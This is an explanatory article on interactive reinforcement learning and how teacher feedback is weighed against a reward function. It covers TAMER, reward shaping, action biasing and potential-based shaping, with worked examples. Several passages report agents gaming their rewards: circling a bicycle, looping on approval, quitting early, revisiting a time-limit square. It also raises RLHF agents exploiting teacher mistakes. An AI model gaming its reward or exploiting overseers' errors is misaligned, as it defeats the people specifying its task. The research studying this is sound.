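# Weighing teacher feedback against a reward function in interactive reinforcement learning

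## The two signals and why they need weighing

Interactive reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns a task by trial and error while a teacher judges what it does. The agent gets information from a reward function, which is a programmed rule that gives it a number for each step, and from the teacher, who may be a person, another program or a sensor. Designers add a teacher mainly to reduce the number of attempts the agent needs. An agent that starts with no knowledge often needs hundreds of attempts, and sometimes hundreds of thousands. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) gives the example of a robotic car, which cannot take a thousand attempts to learn to drive on mountain roads. The teacher and the reward function can disagree, and the designer then has to decide how much each should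 count.

### Learning from reward alone

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) uses a version of Pac-Man small enough to follow by hand, with a five-by-five grid, two food pellets and one ghost. The state is everything the agent knows about the board at a given moment, which in this game is Pac-Man's position, the ghost's position and direction, and which pellets remain. The actions are up, down, left and right. The reward function gives 10 points for eating a pellet and 500 for clearing the board, and subtracts 1 point for every time step and 500 for losing to the ghost.

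A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action to take or a probability for each action. The agent compares policies by their long-run success, measured as the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones shrunk by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. Suppose the ghost is far away and Pac-Man is two moves from the last pellet. The first move earns −1 for the time. The second earns −1 for the time, 10 for the pellet and 500 for the win, for a total of 509. With γ = 0.9, the return from the first move is −1 + 0.9 × 509 = 457.1. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the return from a given action in a given state.

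At the start the agent has no idea of these figures. In Q-learning it keeps a table with one Q-value for each pair of state and action, and after every move it corrects the entry it has just used:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward for the move, s′ is the state the agent reaches, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) uses an α of 0.05 and a γ of 0.9 on similar Pac-Man boards. If every entry starts at zero, the first win raises the entry for the final move to 0.05 × 509, or about 25. The entry for the move before it gains nothing from that win, because the state it led to still had a value of zero when the agent updated it. In the second game that entry rises to about 1, while its correct value is 457. The effect of a win moves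 back one step per game, and only a fraction of it is passed on each time.

The agent also has to explore. If it always took the action with the highest Q-value, it would tend to repeat the first thing that worked, so designers add some randomness. With ε-greedy exploration, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε and otherwise takes the best one it knows. Cederborg and colleagues used Boltzmann exploration, which makes the probability of an action proportional to e raised to the power Q/τ. At their setting of τ = 1.5, an action whose Q-value is 1.5 points higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely. Early in training, when the Q-values mean very little, the agent explores without much direction under either method.

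### What a teacher adds

Teacher feedback is a judgement, usually "right" or "wrong", on an action the agent has just taken. It differs from advice, where the teacher suggests an action before the agent acts, and from demonstration, where the teacher controls the agent and the agent records what happens. Feedback is the easiest of the three for the teacher to give. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) point out that some machines, such as a simulated helicopter, are too hard for an ordinary person to control, and that a teacher can often see that a move was bad without being able to work out why. The teacher can still give feedback in both cases.

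Advice still has advantages. With four possible actions, a suggested move carries two bits of information, while a "right" or "wrong" carries only one. People may also be better at giving advice than feedback. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2020) had twenty students teach an agent to solve Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb out. Ten students gave feedback and ten gave advice. The advisers were more accurate and responded at almost twice the share of steps. Twenty people with one episode each is weak evidence, but the result suggests that advice has an advantage beyond carrying more information per response. The advisers could only choose between left and right, so each suggestion carried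 one bit, the same as a yes or no.

### Poor but flawless, rich but flawed

Knox and Stone (2010) give the standard account of how the two signals differ in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*. They describe reward as sparse and delayed. In chess, a typical reward function gives 0 for every move until the game ends, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, so the agent must work out which of its moves deserved the credit. A teacher who understands the game can criticize a blunder as soon as it happens. In Pac-Man, the agent loses 1 point for stepping away from a pellet to dodge the ghost, just as it does for a pointless step, but a teacher can immediately label the dodge "right".

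However, Knox and Stone call reward "flawless by definition", because the reward function and the rules of the environment together determine which behaviour is optimal. Human teachers make mistakes, get bored and often have low standards. Reward is flawless only for the task as programmed, which may not capture what the programmer wanted.

Knox and Stone (2008) had already built an agent that learned from the teacher's signal alone, called *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). A TAMER agent learns a feedback model, Ĥ(s, a), which predicts the feedback the teacher would give to action a in state s. When feedback arrives, the agent adjusts the model to reduce its prediction error. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the new state. When no feedback arrives, it leaves the model unchanged, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention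 or may have left satisfied.

This is much simpler than Q-learning. The agent seeks only immediate approval and doesn't have to estimate a return, since the teacher has presumably already considered the long run. It usually doesn't need random exploration either, because each "wrong" lowers an action's prediction until another action's is higher. Ĥ also doesn't have to predict the size of the feedback accurately, as long as it ranks the actions in each state as the teacher would.

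The results fit the contrast rather well, since agents trained by teachers quickly reach decent play and then tend to stop improving. Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris, and after two practice runs their agents cleared about 66 lines per game by the third game. None of the earlier learning programs in Knox and Stone's comparison cleared more than about 5 by then, but the best of them, a genetic algorithm, reached 586,103 lines after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, TAMER agents beat a well-tuned reinforcement learner for the first five episodes, and then the learner caught up.

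Knox and colleagues argued in 2009 against adding the two signals together, which is the simplest way to use both. Feedback is useful because it judges a single action and already takes the future into account, and adding it to the reward loses this advantage. Adding also requires a point value for each "right", and nobody knows whether that should be 10, like a pellet, or 500, like a win. They saw two ways to set the value, extensive tuning for each task (and probably for each teacher) or a teacher who understands the reward function. The second rules out most of the people the method is meant for.

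### Which action did the teacher mean?

Before an agent can weigh a piece of feedback, it has to identify which of its actions the feedback refers to. This is easy in Tetris, where the agent makes less than one move per second. In Mountain Car, the agent acted roughly every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a person had seen a mistake and pressed a key, it had already acted again.

Knox and Stone spread the credit for each key press over recent actions. They assume that the press responds to a single earlier action, and they credit each recent action according to the probability that it was the one. To calculate this, they need a probability distribution of human response delays. Knox and colleagues based theirs on the psychologist William Hockley's measurements of how long people take to search a display and press a button. The distribution of those times rises quickly to a peak and then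 falls slowly, a shape that a gamma distribution fits well. Their example has a shape parameter of 2.0 and a scale of 0.28 seconds. Knox and Stone give no credit to the last 0.2 seconds before a key press, because nobody reacts that fast.

An action's credit is the area under the curve between its start and end times, measured back from the key press. If each action lasts half a second and the curve starts 0.2 seconds back, the latest action gets about 29 per cent of the credit, the one before it 49 per cent, the one before that 17 per cent, and all older actions share the remaining 5 per cent. The agent blends the descriptions of these actions in those proportions, predicts the feedback for the blend, and uses the error to correct Ĥ. In the Mountain Car experiment, Knox and Stone used a cruder, flat curve from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds, which worked well enough.

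The curve rests on the shaky assumption that feedback is only about past behavior, when people also comment on what they think is coming. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal in a simulated kitchen, where 15 of 18 teachers rewarded the agent for objects it had not yet touched. Similarly, a dog owner might shout "No!" at a dog that is still only staring at a cupcake.

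### How often teachers respond, and how often they are right

Griffith and colleagues describe a teacher with two numbers. Feedback likelihood, L, is the probability that the teacher gives feedback after an action. Consistency, C, is the probability that a piece of feedback agrees with the optimal policy. With L = 0.5 and C = 0.8, the teacher judges about fifty of every hundred actions and gets about forty of those judgements right. A teacher with C = 1 is always right, while feedback from a teacher with C = 0.5 is no better than chance. A teacher with C = 0 is always wrong, which is as useful as always being right if the agent knows to reverse the feedback.

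Real values of L and C are hard to obtain. In Cederborg and colleagues' experiment, the 26 people who taught a Pac-Man agent stayed silent 30 per cent of the time on average, so L was about 0.7. The experimenters assumed that C was also 0.7.

A single value of C also covers several different kinds of error. The mildest is the slip. Griffith and colleagues assume that the teacher knows the right answer but that noise sometimes flips it on the way to the agent, as when the teacher presses the wrong key. Slips are independent of one another, so repeated feedback corrects for them.

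Teachers' feedback changes as they tire. Bignold and colleagues recall an earlier study in which people who had to answer a stream of questions from a learning program said they would "turn their brain off". Knox and colleagues suspected that teachers also raise their standards as the agent improves, so a move praised in the first game earns no praise in the tenth. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the established safety guarantees are for fixed signals, while feedback shifts during training.

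Teachers can also misunderstand the task, a problem that *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Teachers* (2021) lists alongside short attention spans. In a milder form of this problem, the teacher knows only one good way to do the task. Cederborg and colleagues built a simulated teacher from a policy that always won, and it marked other winning moves as wrong because they differed from its own. On one board, agents averaged 354 points with no teacher, 372 with this simulated expert and 413 with ordinary people, who accepted more than one strategy.

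The most awkward errors recur in particular states. Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz give the examples of a vision system that loses sight of objects beyond a certain range and a human teacher who gets confused. Cederborg and colleagues assume that errors are independent, but concede in a footnote that somebody who misjudges a position once will probably misjudge it again. If a teacher is right 70 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, the majority of five judgements on the same move is right 84 per cent of the time, and the majority of twenty-five about 98 per cent. If the teacher is instead always right about 70 per cent of moves and always wrong about the rest, the majority is right 70 per cent of the time however many judgements the agent collects, and each new judgement makes the agent more confident in the mistakes. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) describes a line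 of research on robots that treats bad input as a local failure of supervision rather than as uniform noise.

### Who is allowed to be wrong

C measures the teacher against the optimal policy, which comes from the reward function. This makes sense only if the reward function is right, which is one of three assumptions a designer can make.

This assumption treats the reward as correct and the teacher as fallible. Knox, Setapen and Stone (2011) adopt it explicitly in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. Reward still determines which behaviour is optimal, and the teacher's influence must not change which policies are optimal once the teacher has gone. A bad teacher then slows the agent's learning but should not make its final policy worse. This seems reasonable for games, where the score is more or less the task.

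The reverse assumption is that the teacher is right and the reward function is wrong or missing. TAMER works this way, and so does reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method developers use to fit large language models to people's preferences. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) covers only systems in which human feedback is "the only source of truth about the objective". Kaufmann and colleagues want such systems because good reward functions are hard to write. It is not obvious what a household robot should score points for, and some agents have quit a game early to avoid negative rewards. But nothing else in these systems can catch the teacher's mistakes, and Kaufmann and colleagues mention the worry that an agent may learn to exploit those mistakes.

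Both signals can also be fallible, as in *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*. A proxy reward is a reward function that only approximates what its designers want. Outside games, this is probably the most realistic of the three cases. It is also the hardest to work with, because neither signal can be used as the standard for judging the other, and an agent provably cannot, in general, repair a corrupted reward function unaided.

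A designer who has settled this question still has to decide where in the learner the feedback should enter. Knox and Stone tried eight ways in 2010. The designer must also choose a trust weight, which sets how strongly feedback influences the agent compared with the reward function. The designer can fix this weight in advance or let the agent estimate it by checking how often the teacher's choices match those of several stored policies. These policies take more memory and computing time as the number of states grows. An agent can also learn from results which feedback to trust, but those results are measured by reward, so a designer who doubts the reward function needs another source of evidence. The designer then needs to test the design, preferably with teachers whose mistakes are as persistent as those of real people.

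## Where feedback enters the learning algorithm

Feedback can change the reward the agent learns from, the Q-values (or the information used to calculate them), or only the choice of action. Knox and Stone tested methods of all three kinds in 2010. In their experiment, a person first trained a TAMER agent. After that training ended, a second agent learned the same task from the reward function, with the finished feedback model Ĥ as a guide. Knox and Stone later called this arrangement sequential TAMER+RL.

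The methods were intended to work with any learner that estimates Q-values. They were also intended to reduce the influence of Ĥ over time, so that the reward function alone would determine the final policy.

### The eight methods

In the formulas below, w is a weight that shrinks during learning, c is a constant, and "argmax Ĥ" means the action with the highest predicted feedback in the current state. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, named the four most successful methods reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing. The other names are descriptive.

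| What changes | Method | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Reward shaping | R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a) |
| Reward | Potential-based shaping | R′ = R + c · [φ(new state) − φ(old state)], with φ(s) = the highest Ĥ(s, a) in s |
| Q-values or inputs | Extra feature | f′ = f with Ĥ(s, a) appended |
| Q-values or inputs | Q initialization | Q(s, a) starts near c · Ĥ(s, a) |
| Q-values or inputs | Q augmentation | Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) + c · Ĥ(s, a), wherever the agent uses Q |
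| Q-values or inputs | Extra action | A′ = A plus the action "argmax Ĥ" |
| Choice of action | Action biasing | a = argmax [Q(s, a) + w · Ĥ(s, a)] |
| Choice of action | Control sharing | P(a = argmax Ĥ) = p |

Reward shaping is the obvious method, and Thomaz and Breazeal's kitchen agent had already used a version of it, adding the teacher's raw feedback to its reward without modeling the feedback first. Potential-based shaping increases the agent's reward when it moves to a state whose best action has higher predicted feedback than the previous state's best action, and reduces the reward when the predicted feedback is lower.

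The methods in the middle group change the learner's estimates. The learner calculates each Q-value from features, which are numbers describing the state and the action. The extra-feature method adds Ĥ as another feature, and the learner works out how much to rely on it. For Q initialization, Knox and Stone trained the Q-function to approximate a multiple of Ĥ on 100,000 random state-action pairs before normal learning began. Q augmentation adds a multiple of Ĥ to every Q-value, both when the agent chooses an action and when it calculates a correction to Q. The multiple stays constant, but later corrections can offset it. The extra-action method gives the agent one more action, "do what the TAMER agent would do", with its own starting Q-value.

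Action biasing uses Ĥ only when the agent chooses an action, and the agent learns its Q-values from reward alone. Control sharing is a cruder method in which the agent takes the action that Ĥ ranks highest with probability p and otherwise chooses as usual. Knox and Stone started p at 1 and multiplied it by 0.98 after each episode, so the agent follows Ĥ in every move of the first episode and in about half its moves by the thirty-fifth. Policy shaping, a later method, also combines feedback and reward only when the agent chooses an action.

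### The Mountain Car test

The learner was SARSA(λ), a close relative of Q-learning. It corrects a Q-value using the action the agent actually takes next, whereas Q-learning uses the best available action, and it applies part of each correction to earlier moves. The car's position and velocity vary continuously, so a table can't list every state. The learner instead estimated Q-values from a grid of overlapping bell-shaped functions for each of the three actions (accelerate one way, accelerate the other way, or coast). The agent lost 1 point for each step before the goal, so an episode's score is essentially the negative of its number of steps.

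Knox and Stone took two feedback models, the best and one from the middle of the ranking, from the 19 people who had trained TAMER agents on this task. Both models gave predictions between −1 and +1. Each method had at least 30 runs of 500 episodes. The weights for reward shaping and action biasing were multiplied by 0.98 each episode, as was p. Knox and Stone tried four to six values of each method's adjustable parameter, all powers of ten, and reported results for the best one, which makes every method look somewhat better.

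Action biasing collected the most reward over the 500 episodes with both feedback models, and control sharing came second. Only these two and reward shaping beat the unaided learner whether the Q-values started high or low. Q augmentation beat it only when they started low. Q initialization helped a little, and potential-based shaping had the least influence of the eight methods. The extra action helped considerably with the best teacher's model but did much worse with the typical teacher's. Adding Ĥ as a feature was consistently worse than having no teacher, probably because changing that feature's weight shifts the Q-values of every state and action.

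A TAMER agent that simply follows a good Ĥ plays well from the first episode, so its cumulative score is hard to beat. Only action biasing and control sharing achieved a higher cumulative score than the TAMER agent trained by the best teacher.

Knox and Stone measured final reward as the average over the last 100 episodes. With low starting Q-values, every method except the extra feature and the extra action improved on the unaided learner, though potential-based shaping did so only marginally with one of the models. The teacher's feedback seems to have done more than speed up learning, since almost all the methods that beat the unaided learner after 500 episodes were still ahead when it was given 1,000. Over the last 100 of those, the unaided learner averaged −98.8 at its better setting.

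Three of the four best methods had a weight that faded gradually, and none of the four worst did. Gradual fading may have helped, but its effect is hard to separate from other differences between the methods. Three of the four worst also altered the learner's estimates or inputs at the start. Knox and Stone had tuned the learner's settings without those alterations and kept the same settings for all eight methods, so some of the worst methods may have needed only retuning.

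### Why low starting values helped

The unaided learner did best when its Q-values started at 0, but almost every combination with Ĥ did better when they started at about −120.

Every step gives a reward of −1, so a Q-value that starts at 0 can only fall. Suppose Ĥ biases the agent towards accelerating left. The agent tries that action and lowers its Q-value, while the untried actions stay at 0. The action the teacher favours now has the lowest Q-value of the three. The agent can learn that the other two are overvalued only by trying them, but Ĥ biases it against doing so.

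Knox and Stone chose a low initial Q-value of −120 because a good policy reaches the goal in roughly 120 steps or fewer. If the action favoured by Ĥ leads to the goal in 100 steps, its correct value is −100, so its Q-value rises above those of the untried actions and reinforces the guidance. If Ĥ is poor and the climb takes 300 steps, the Q-value falls below −120, which counteracts the guidance by making the untried actions look better.

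High starting values are meant to push an unaided agent to try everything. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, recalls that when Q-values start too low, the time an agent needs to find a goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, high values keep that growth polynomial. An agent with a decent teacher needs this push less, because Ĥ already leads it towards the goal.

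### The retest on a second task

The 2010 results came from a single task, and each method used its best weight, which a designer wouldn't know for a new task. Knox and Stone dealt with both problems in 2012. They retested reward shaping, Q augmentation, action biasing and control sharing on Mountain Car, using the old training records, and on cart pole, where the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. The agent earns +1 for each step the pole stays up. One of the two authors trained the feedback model for cart pole, and each run lasted 150 episodes. To succeed fully, a method had to beat both the unaided learner and the TAMER agent, over the whole run and at the end of it.

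Action biasing and control sharing succeeded fully on both Mountain Car and cart pole. Q augmentation succeeded fully only on cart pole, where it scored significantly lower than the other two methods. Reward shaping helped on Mountain Car but made no significant difference on cart pole, even at the best weight tested.

Knox and Stone then varied the weight and compared how badly each method did at its worst setting, how wide a range of weights helped, and whether any one weight worked on both tasks. Action biasing and control sharing again did best, followed by Q augmentation, with reward shaping last. On Mountain Car, the largest weight that had worked was 100 for action biasing and 10 for reward shaping, so a designer who has to guess the weight has more room for error with action biasing.

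Q augmentation is the most informative of the four methods because it differs from action biasing in only one way. The two are identical when the agent chooses an action, but Q augmentation also uses Ĥ to update the Q-values, and it did worse. Reward shaping, which affects only the updates, did worse still. Knox and Stone concluded that methods do better the more directly they affect the choice of action, and worse the more they affect the update. The pattern is strong for such a small study, but it rests on two simple control tasks and one learning algorithm. Their conclusion also went against common practice, since researchers who wanted to combine human feedback with reinforcement learning had mostly proposed reward shaping.

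### How approval becomes the goal

A bonus can change which policy is optimal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a lecture on earlier work by Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, gives a bicycle example that is easy to adapt to teacher feedback. The bicycle starts on the first of four squares in a row, with the goal just beyond the fourth. Each step costs 1 point, except the step into the goal, which earns 100. With no discounting, the best policy is to go straight to the goal, for a total of −3 + 100 = 97.

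Suppose a teacher says "right" whenever the bicycle moves towards the goal and stays silent when it moves away, and the designer counts each "right" as 3 points. A step forward earns −1 + 3 = 2 points, and a step back earns −1. Going forward and back gains 1 point and leaves the bicycle where it started. It can repeat this indefinitely, so reaching the goal is no longer optimal, even though the teacher said "right" only for correct moves.

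In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

An agent would gain nothing by repeatedly stepping forward and back if its teacher objected to each backward step as strongly as they praised each forward one, but people don't do this reliably. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone report that human teachers tend towards positive feedback, which creates what they call "positive circuits" when an agent heavily weights future feedback.

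People seem to intend their feedback as a comment on the learner's action rather than as a reward for it to maximize. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015) describes two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, one on isolated actions and one on a learner that changed over time. In both, the first interpretation fitted people's feedback better than the second.

The mathematics of reward shaping shows where the two readings diverge. If the agent adds Ĥ to the reward, it learns the sum of two returns:

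Q = Q_R + Q_Ĥ

Q_R is the expected total of future reward, and Q_Ĥ is the expected total of future approval, discounted at the same rate. Knox and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that the two rates can differ. If the discount factor for feedback is zero, approval in later steps doesn't count, and Q_Ĥ equals Ĥ. The agent already has Ĥ, so it only needs to learn Q_R and pick the action with the highest Q_R + Ĥ, which is called action biasing. Reward shaping and action biasing are therefore two ends of a scale that runs from discounting future approval at the same rate as reward to ignoring it.

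Their experiment compared reward shaping with action biasing. Two of the researchers taught Mountain Car agents for ten episodes, starting after 0, 20 or 60 episodes of learning from reward alone. The agents continued to learn from reward throughout, and the influence of Ĥ varied by state. Both methods improved performance during the teaching. Scores under reward shaping fell sharply within 50 episodes after the teaching ended and took roughly another 100 episodes to recover. Across conditions, mean reward per episode ranged from −131 to −162 with reward shaping and from −98 to −104 with action biasing.

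Knox and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way the agent accumulates predicted approval from one state to the next. The size of the bonus makes this plausible. At the full weight of 10, an action with a predicted feedback of +0.8 would receive a bonus of 8 points and a penalty of 1, so the agent could gain 7 points for each further step in the valley, but only until it reached the goal.

### Potential-based shaping

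Ng, Harada and Russell found in 1999 how to add a bonus without changing which policies are optimal. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the bonus for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the bicycle's four squares have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 and there is no discounting, a step forward still earns −1 + 3 = 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. The round trip totals −2 points, the same as without a teacher.

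The same cancellation works on any route. The agent gains a state's potential when it arrives and loses it when it leaves, so by the end only the starting state's potential remains. That amount is the same whatever the agent does, so it can't change which policy is best. The final state needs a potential of zero, since the agent never leaves it and would never lose what it gained there. The bicycle's last step then gives 100 − 9 = 91, and the direct route totals 2 + 2 + 2 + 91 = 97, the same as without the bonus.

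Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of fixed bonus can give this guarantee for every environment. The theorem doesn't apply to reward shaping with a fading weight, because that bonus shrinks over time. Once the bonus is gone, the agent learns from the reward function alone, but it may still have to unlearn Q-values distorted over many episodes.

The guarantee did not help Knox and Stone much, because their version discarded the most useful part of the feedback. They set the potential of a state to the highest predicted feedback among its actions. Suppose that in one state Ĥ is +0.8 for accelerating left and −0.5 for accelerating right, and that in the next state the values are reversed. Both states have a potential of 0.8, so without discounting, moving from one to the other earns no bonus, whether the car took the good action or the bad one. Knox and Stone took the weak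 result as a sign that people's feedback ranks the actions within a state but carries little information about which states are better. They added that their teachers may have adapted to TAMER, which does not use comparisons between states.

Wiewiora proved that giving a Q-learning agent the potential-based bonus has the same effect on its behavior as adding Φ(s) to all its initial Q-values in each state s. If one agent gets the bonus, the other gets the added values, and both have the same experiences, each update changes their Q-values by the same amount. Their Q-values therefore always differ by Φ(s), which is equal for all actions in a state. Both ε-greedy and Boltzmann exploration depend only on the differences between actions, so the two agents behave identically. The potential can only raise or lower the values of all actions in a state together, but a teacher's "right" or "wrong"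 is mostly about which action the agent chose.

A good potential does not ensure fast learning either. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) tested the best possible potential, the true value of each state under the optimal policy, on a 25-by-25 grid. With this potential, each optimal move earns zero and any other move earns less. Agents whose Q-values started at 0 learned quickly, but those that started at −1 or +1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps. An agent that starts at +1 has to try every action in a state, perhaps several times, before it can identify the best one. For an agent that starts at −1, even a poor move can raise its own Q-value, so the agent may settle on whichever move it tried early.

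To correct this, Müller and Kudenko shift all the potentials by a constant chosen to fit the starting Q-values and the usual reward per step. In their Mountain Car experiment, γ was 0.99 and each step carried a 1-point penalty. Subtracting 100 from the potential of every state except the final ones adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point to each ordinary step, which cancels the penalty. Of the shifts they tried, this one most reliably gave the best policies.

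As a side effect, the shift also gives the agent a large bonus for entering any final state, because those states keep their potential of zero. This includes whatever state the agent is in when a time limit ends the episode. In one of the grid experiments, some agents kept returning to a square where the time limit had once stopped them and never learned to reach the goal.

A designer could assign potentials to state-action pairs, which would preserve the teacher's ranking of actions. Knox and Stone note that Q augmentation is nearly equivalent to this, and in 2012 it performed worse than action biasing. In 2015, Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a scheme in which the agent learns the potential during training, from any feedback. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues found an error in its proof in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020). The scheme corrected for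 the potential's initial value, but the current value biased the Q-values. On a two-by-two grid, with a simulated expert who rewarded moves away from the goal, agents using the scheme failed to find the optimal policy. A corrected version found it, but learned more slowly than an agent without advice, even when the expert gave good advice.

### Guiding only the choice

Action biasing needs no potential, since it never touches the reward. Suppose an agent has a Q-value of −60 for accelerating left and −58 for accelerating right, and that the predicted feedback is +0.8 for left and −0.5 for right. With a weight of 10, the scores are:

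left: −60 + 10 × 0.8 = −52
right: −58 + 10 × (−0.5) = −63

The agent goes left. After 100 episodes, the weight has fallen to 10 × 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 1.33. If the Q-values haven't changed, the scores are now −58.9 for left and −58.7 for right, so the agent goes right. It switches when the weight drops below about 1.54, after 93 episodes.

In practice the Q-values would change, because the agent learns from reward what going left leads to while it is going left. If the teacher was right, the Q-value for left rises and the agent keeps choosing it after the weight has faded. If the teacher was wrong, the Q-value stays low and the agent stops choosing left sooner, since it has no approval to unlearn.

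The size of the disagreement also matters in action biasing. If the Q-value for right were −20, the agent would go right even at the full weight of 10, because right would total −25 and left −52. Under control sharing, it would go left whenever the draw favoured Ĥ, however large the gap. Knox and Stone thought in 2010 that this all-or-nothing choice explained why control sharing collected less reward than action biasing, but in 2012 they found neither method clearly better.

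In the 2011 experiment, some of the feedback models turned out so flawed that an agent following them alone would have looped forever from certain starting positions. This made the experiment an unplanned, harder test of action biasing. With action biasing, agents using the flawed models averaged between −99 and −103 per episode, and agents using sound models averaged between −98 and −104. The agents benefited from the useful parts of the flawed models with almost no loss from the flaws, at least with expert teachers and on one task.

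In 2020, Behboudian and colleagues proposed a similar design called policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES). It also leaves the reward unchanged and guides only the choice of action. A PIES agent learns a second set of long-run values from the advice and adds those to its Q-values, whereas action biasing adds only the predicted feedback for the current action. Behboudian and colleagues argue that PIES is more general because the agent can take into account where following the advice will lead.

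Whether that is an improvement probably depends on the teacher. The simulated expert in the grid experiment gave +1 for each move right or down, and adding up such points over a route makes sense. A person who approves a move has usually considered the rest of the route already, so adding up their judgements would count future consequences twice. PIES limits the damage because its extra values never enter the Q-values and their weight falls to zero.

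The weight in PIES starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode, where C is a number the designer picks. On the two-by-two grid, the best value of C tested was 50 with a good expert and 5 with a bad one. Agents found the optimal policy in both cases, but a designer would have to know beforehand how good the expert was to pick the faster setting.

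## Setting the trust weight in advance

Designers often have to decide how far to trust a teacher before they have seen the teacher at work, as they do when setting the fading rate in PIES. They can use a schedule that raises or lowers the weight according to when and where the teacher has been active. They can also state the teacher's reliability as a number and have the agent calculate the weight from it.

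### A schedule that follows the teacher

In sequential TAMER+RL, shrinking the weight by 2 per cent per episode was enough because the teaching was already over. This schedule fails if the teacher can step in at any time. By episode 200 the weight is below 2 per cent of its starting value, so new feedback would have little effect. Resetting the weight everywhere would also restore the influence of old feedback in states the teacher has not looked at since. In the second half of their 2012 paper, Knox and Stone introduced simultaneous TAMER+RL, in which the agent learns from both signals at once and the weight varies across states.

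The agent describes its situation with overlapping bell-shaped functions, like those the Mountain Car learner uses. Each function has a value f near 1 when the car's position and velocity are close to the function's centre, and near 0 when they are far away. For each function the agent also stores a trace e, between 0 and 1, which records how recently teaching took place in that region. At each step during teaching, the agent updates every trace:

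e ← min(1, e + 0.2 × f)

At every other step it shrinks all the traces by a constant factor. The weight in the current situation is

w = c × (sum of e × f) / (sum of f)

The weight is an average of the traces in which the most active functions count most, multiplied by a constant c that sets the maximum. Suppose two functions are active, with values of 0.8 and 0.2, and recent teaching has raised the first trace to 1 while the second is still 0. The weight is then 0.8c, so with c = 100, action biasing adds 80 times the predicted feedback to the Q-value. In a part of the valley where nobody has taught, the traces are 0 and the agent relies on its Q-values alone. Action biasing uses separate traces for each action, while control sharing needs only one set because it makes one choice per state.

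The gradual rise is a compromise. Teachers need to see quickly that the agent is responding to them. But if the agent switched to the feedback model at the first key press, it would abandon the policy it had learned from reward, and the teacher could no longer comment on that policy.

One of the two authors taught the agents. Teaching began either in the first episode or after the agents had learned from reward alone for 20 episodes of Mountain Car or 25 of cart pole. Action biasing and control sharing both did better than the unaided learner on both tasks. The least clear-cut result was for control sharing on cart pole with late teaching, where agents still earned almost twice as much reward as the unaided learner. However, each condition had only three runs, too few for statistical significance.

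Agents taught from the start collected more reward over the whole run. Knox and Stone also checked whether a teacher who arrives late should erase what the agent has learned. They compared the two groups over the same number of episodes after teaching began. The agents with earlier experience did better in three of the four comparisons and about as well in the fourth, although they had received fewer episodes of teaching.

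This schedule has a weakness, because the traces record only when and where teaching took place. A teacher who guesses raises them as fast as an expert does, so the designer can account for a teacher's reliability only through the choice of c. For action biasing, Knox and Stone set c to 100 in Mountain Car and 200 in cart pole, near the top of the range that had worked in their sequential experiments. The fading limits the damage from a bad teacher only after that teacher stops giving feedback.

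Designers still use schedules to set the trust weight. Liang and Cruz (2026), in *Broad-Persistent Advising in Interactive Reinforcement Learning via Latent State Encoding*, built an agent that stores advice and reuses it in similar situations, with a probability that starts at 80 per cent and then decays. They kept the 80 per cent from an earlier method but slowed the decay so that advice would last longer. Their simulated advisers were right either always or 90 per cent of the time, so the experiments don't show how well the schedule works with a poor adviser.

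A simple schedule can also perform about as well as a learned rule. In *Certified Predictive Value-of-Advice Gating* (2026), a learned rule decided when agents would ask a language model for advice on two tasks from *BabyAI*, a set of grid worlds in which an agent follows written instructions. The results were statistically indistinguishable from those of agents that asked the same number of questions early in training. Agents that always asked did worse than agents that never did, because the model's poor suggestions kept overriding a policy that was improving.

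### From labels to a feedback policy

Advise, the policy-shaping algorithm of Griffith and colleagues, starts from an estimate of the teacher's consistency, C. The agent counts the "right" and "wrong" labels for each action in each state and calculates how likely the action is to be optimal.

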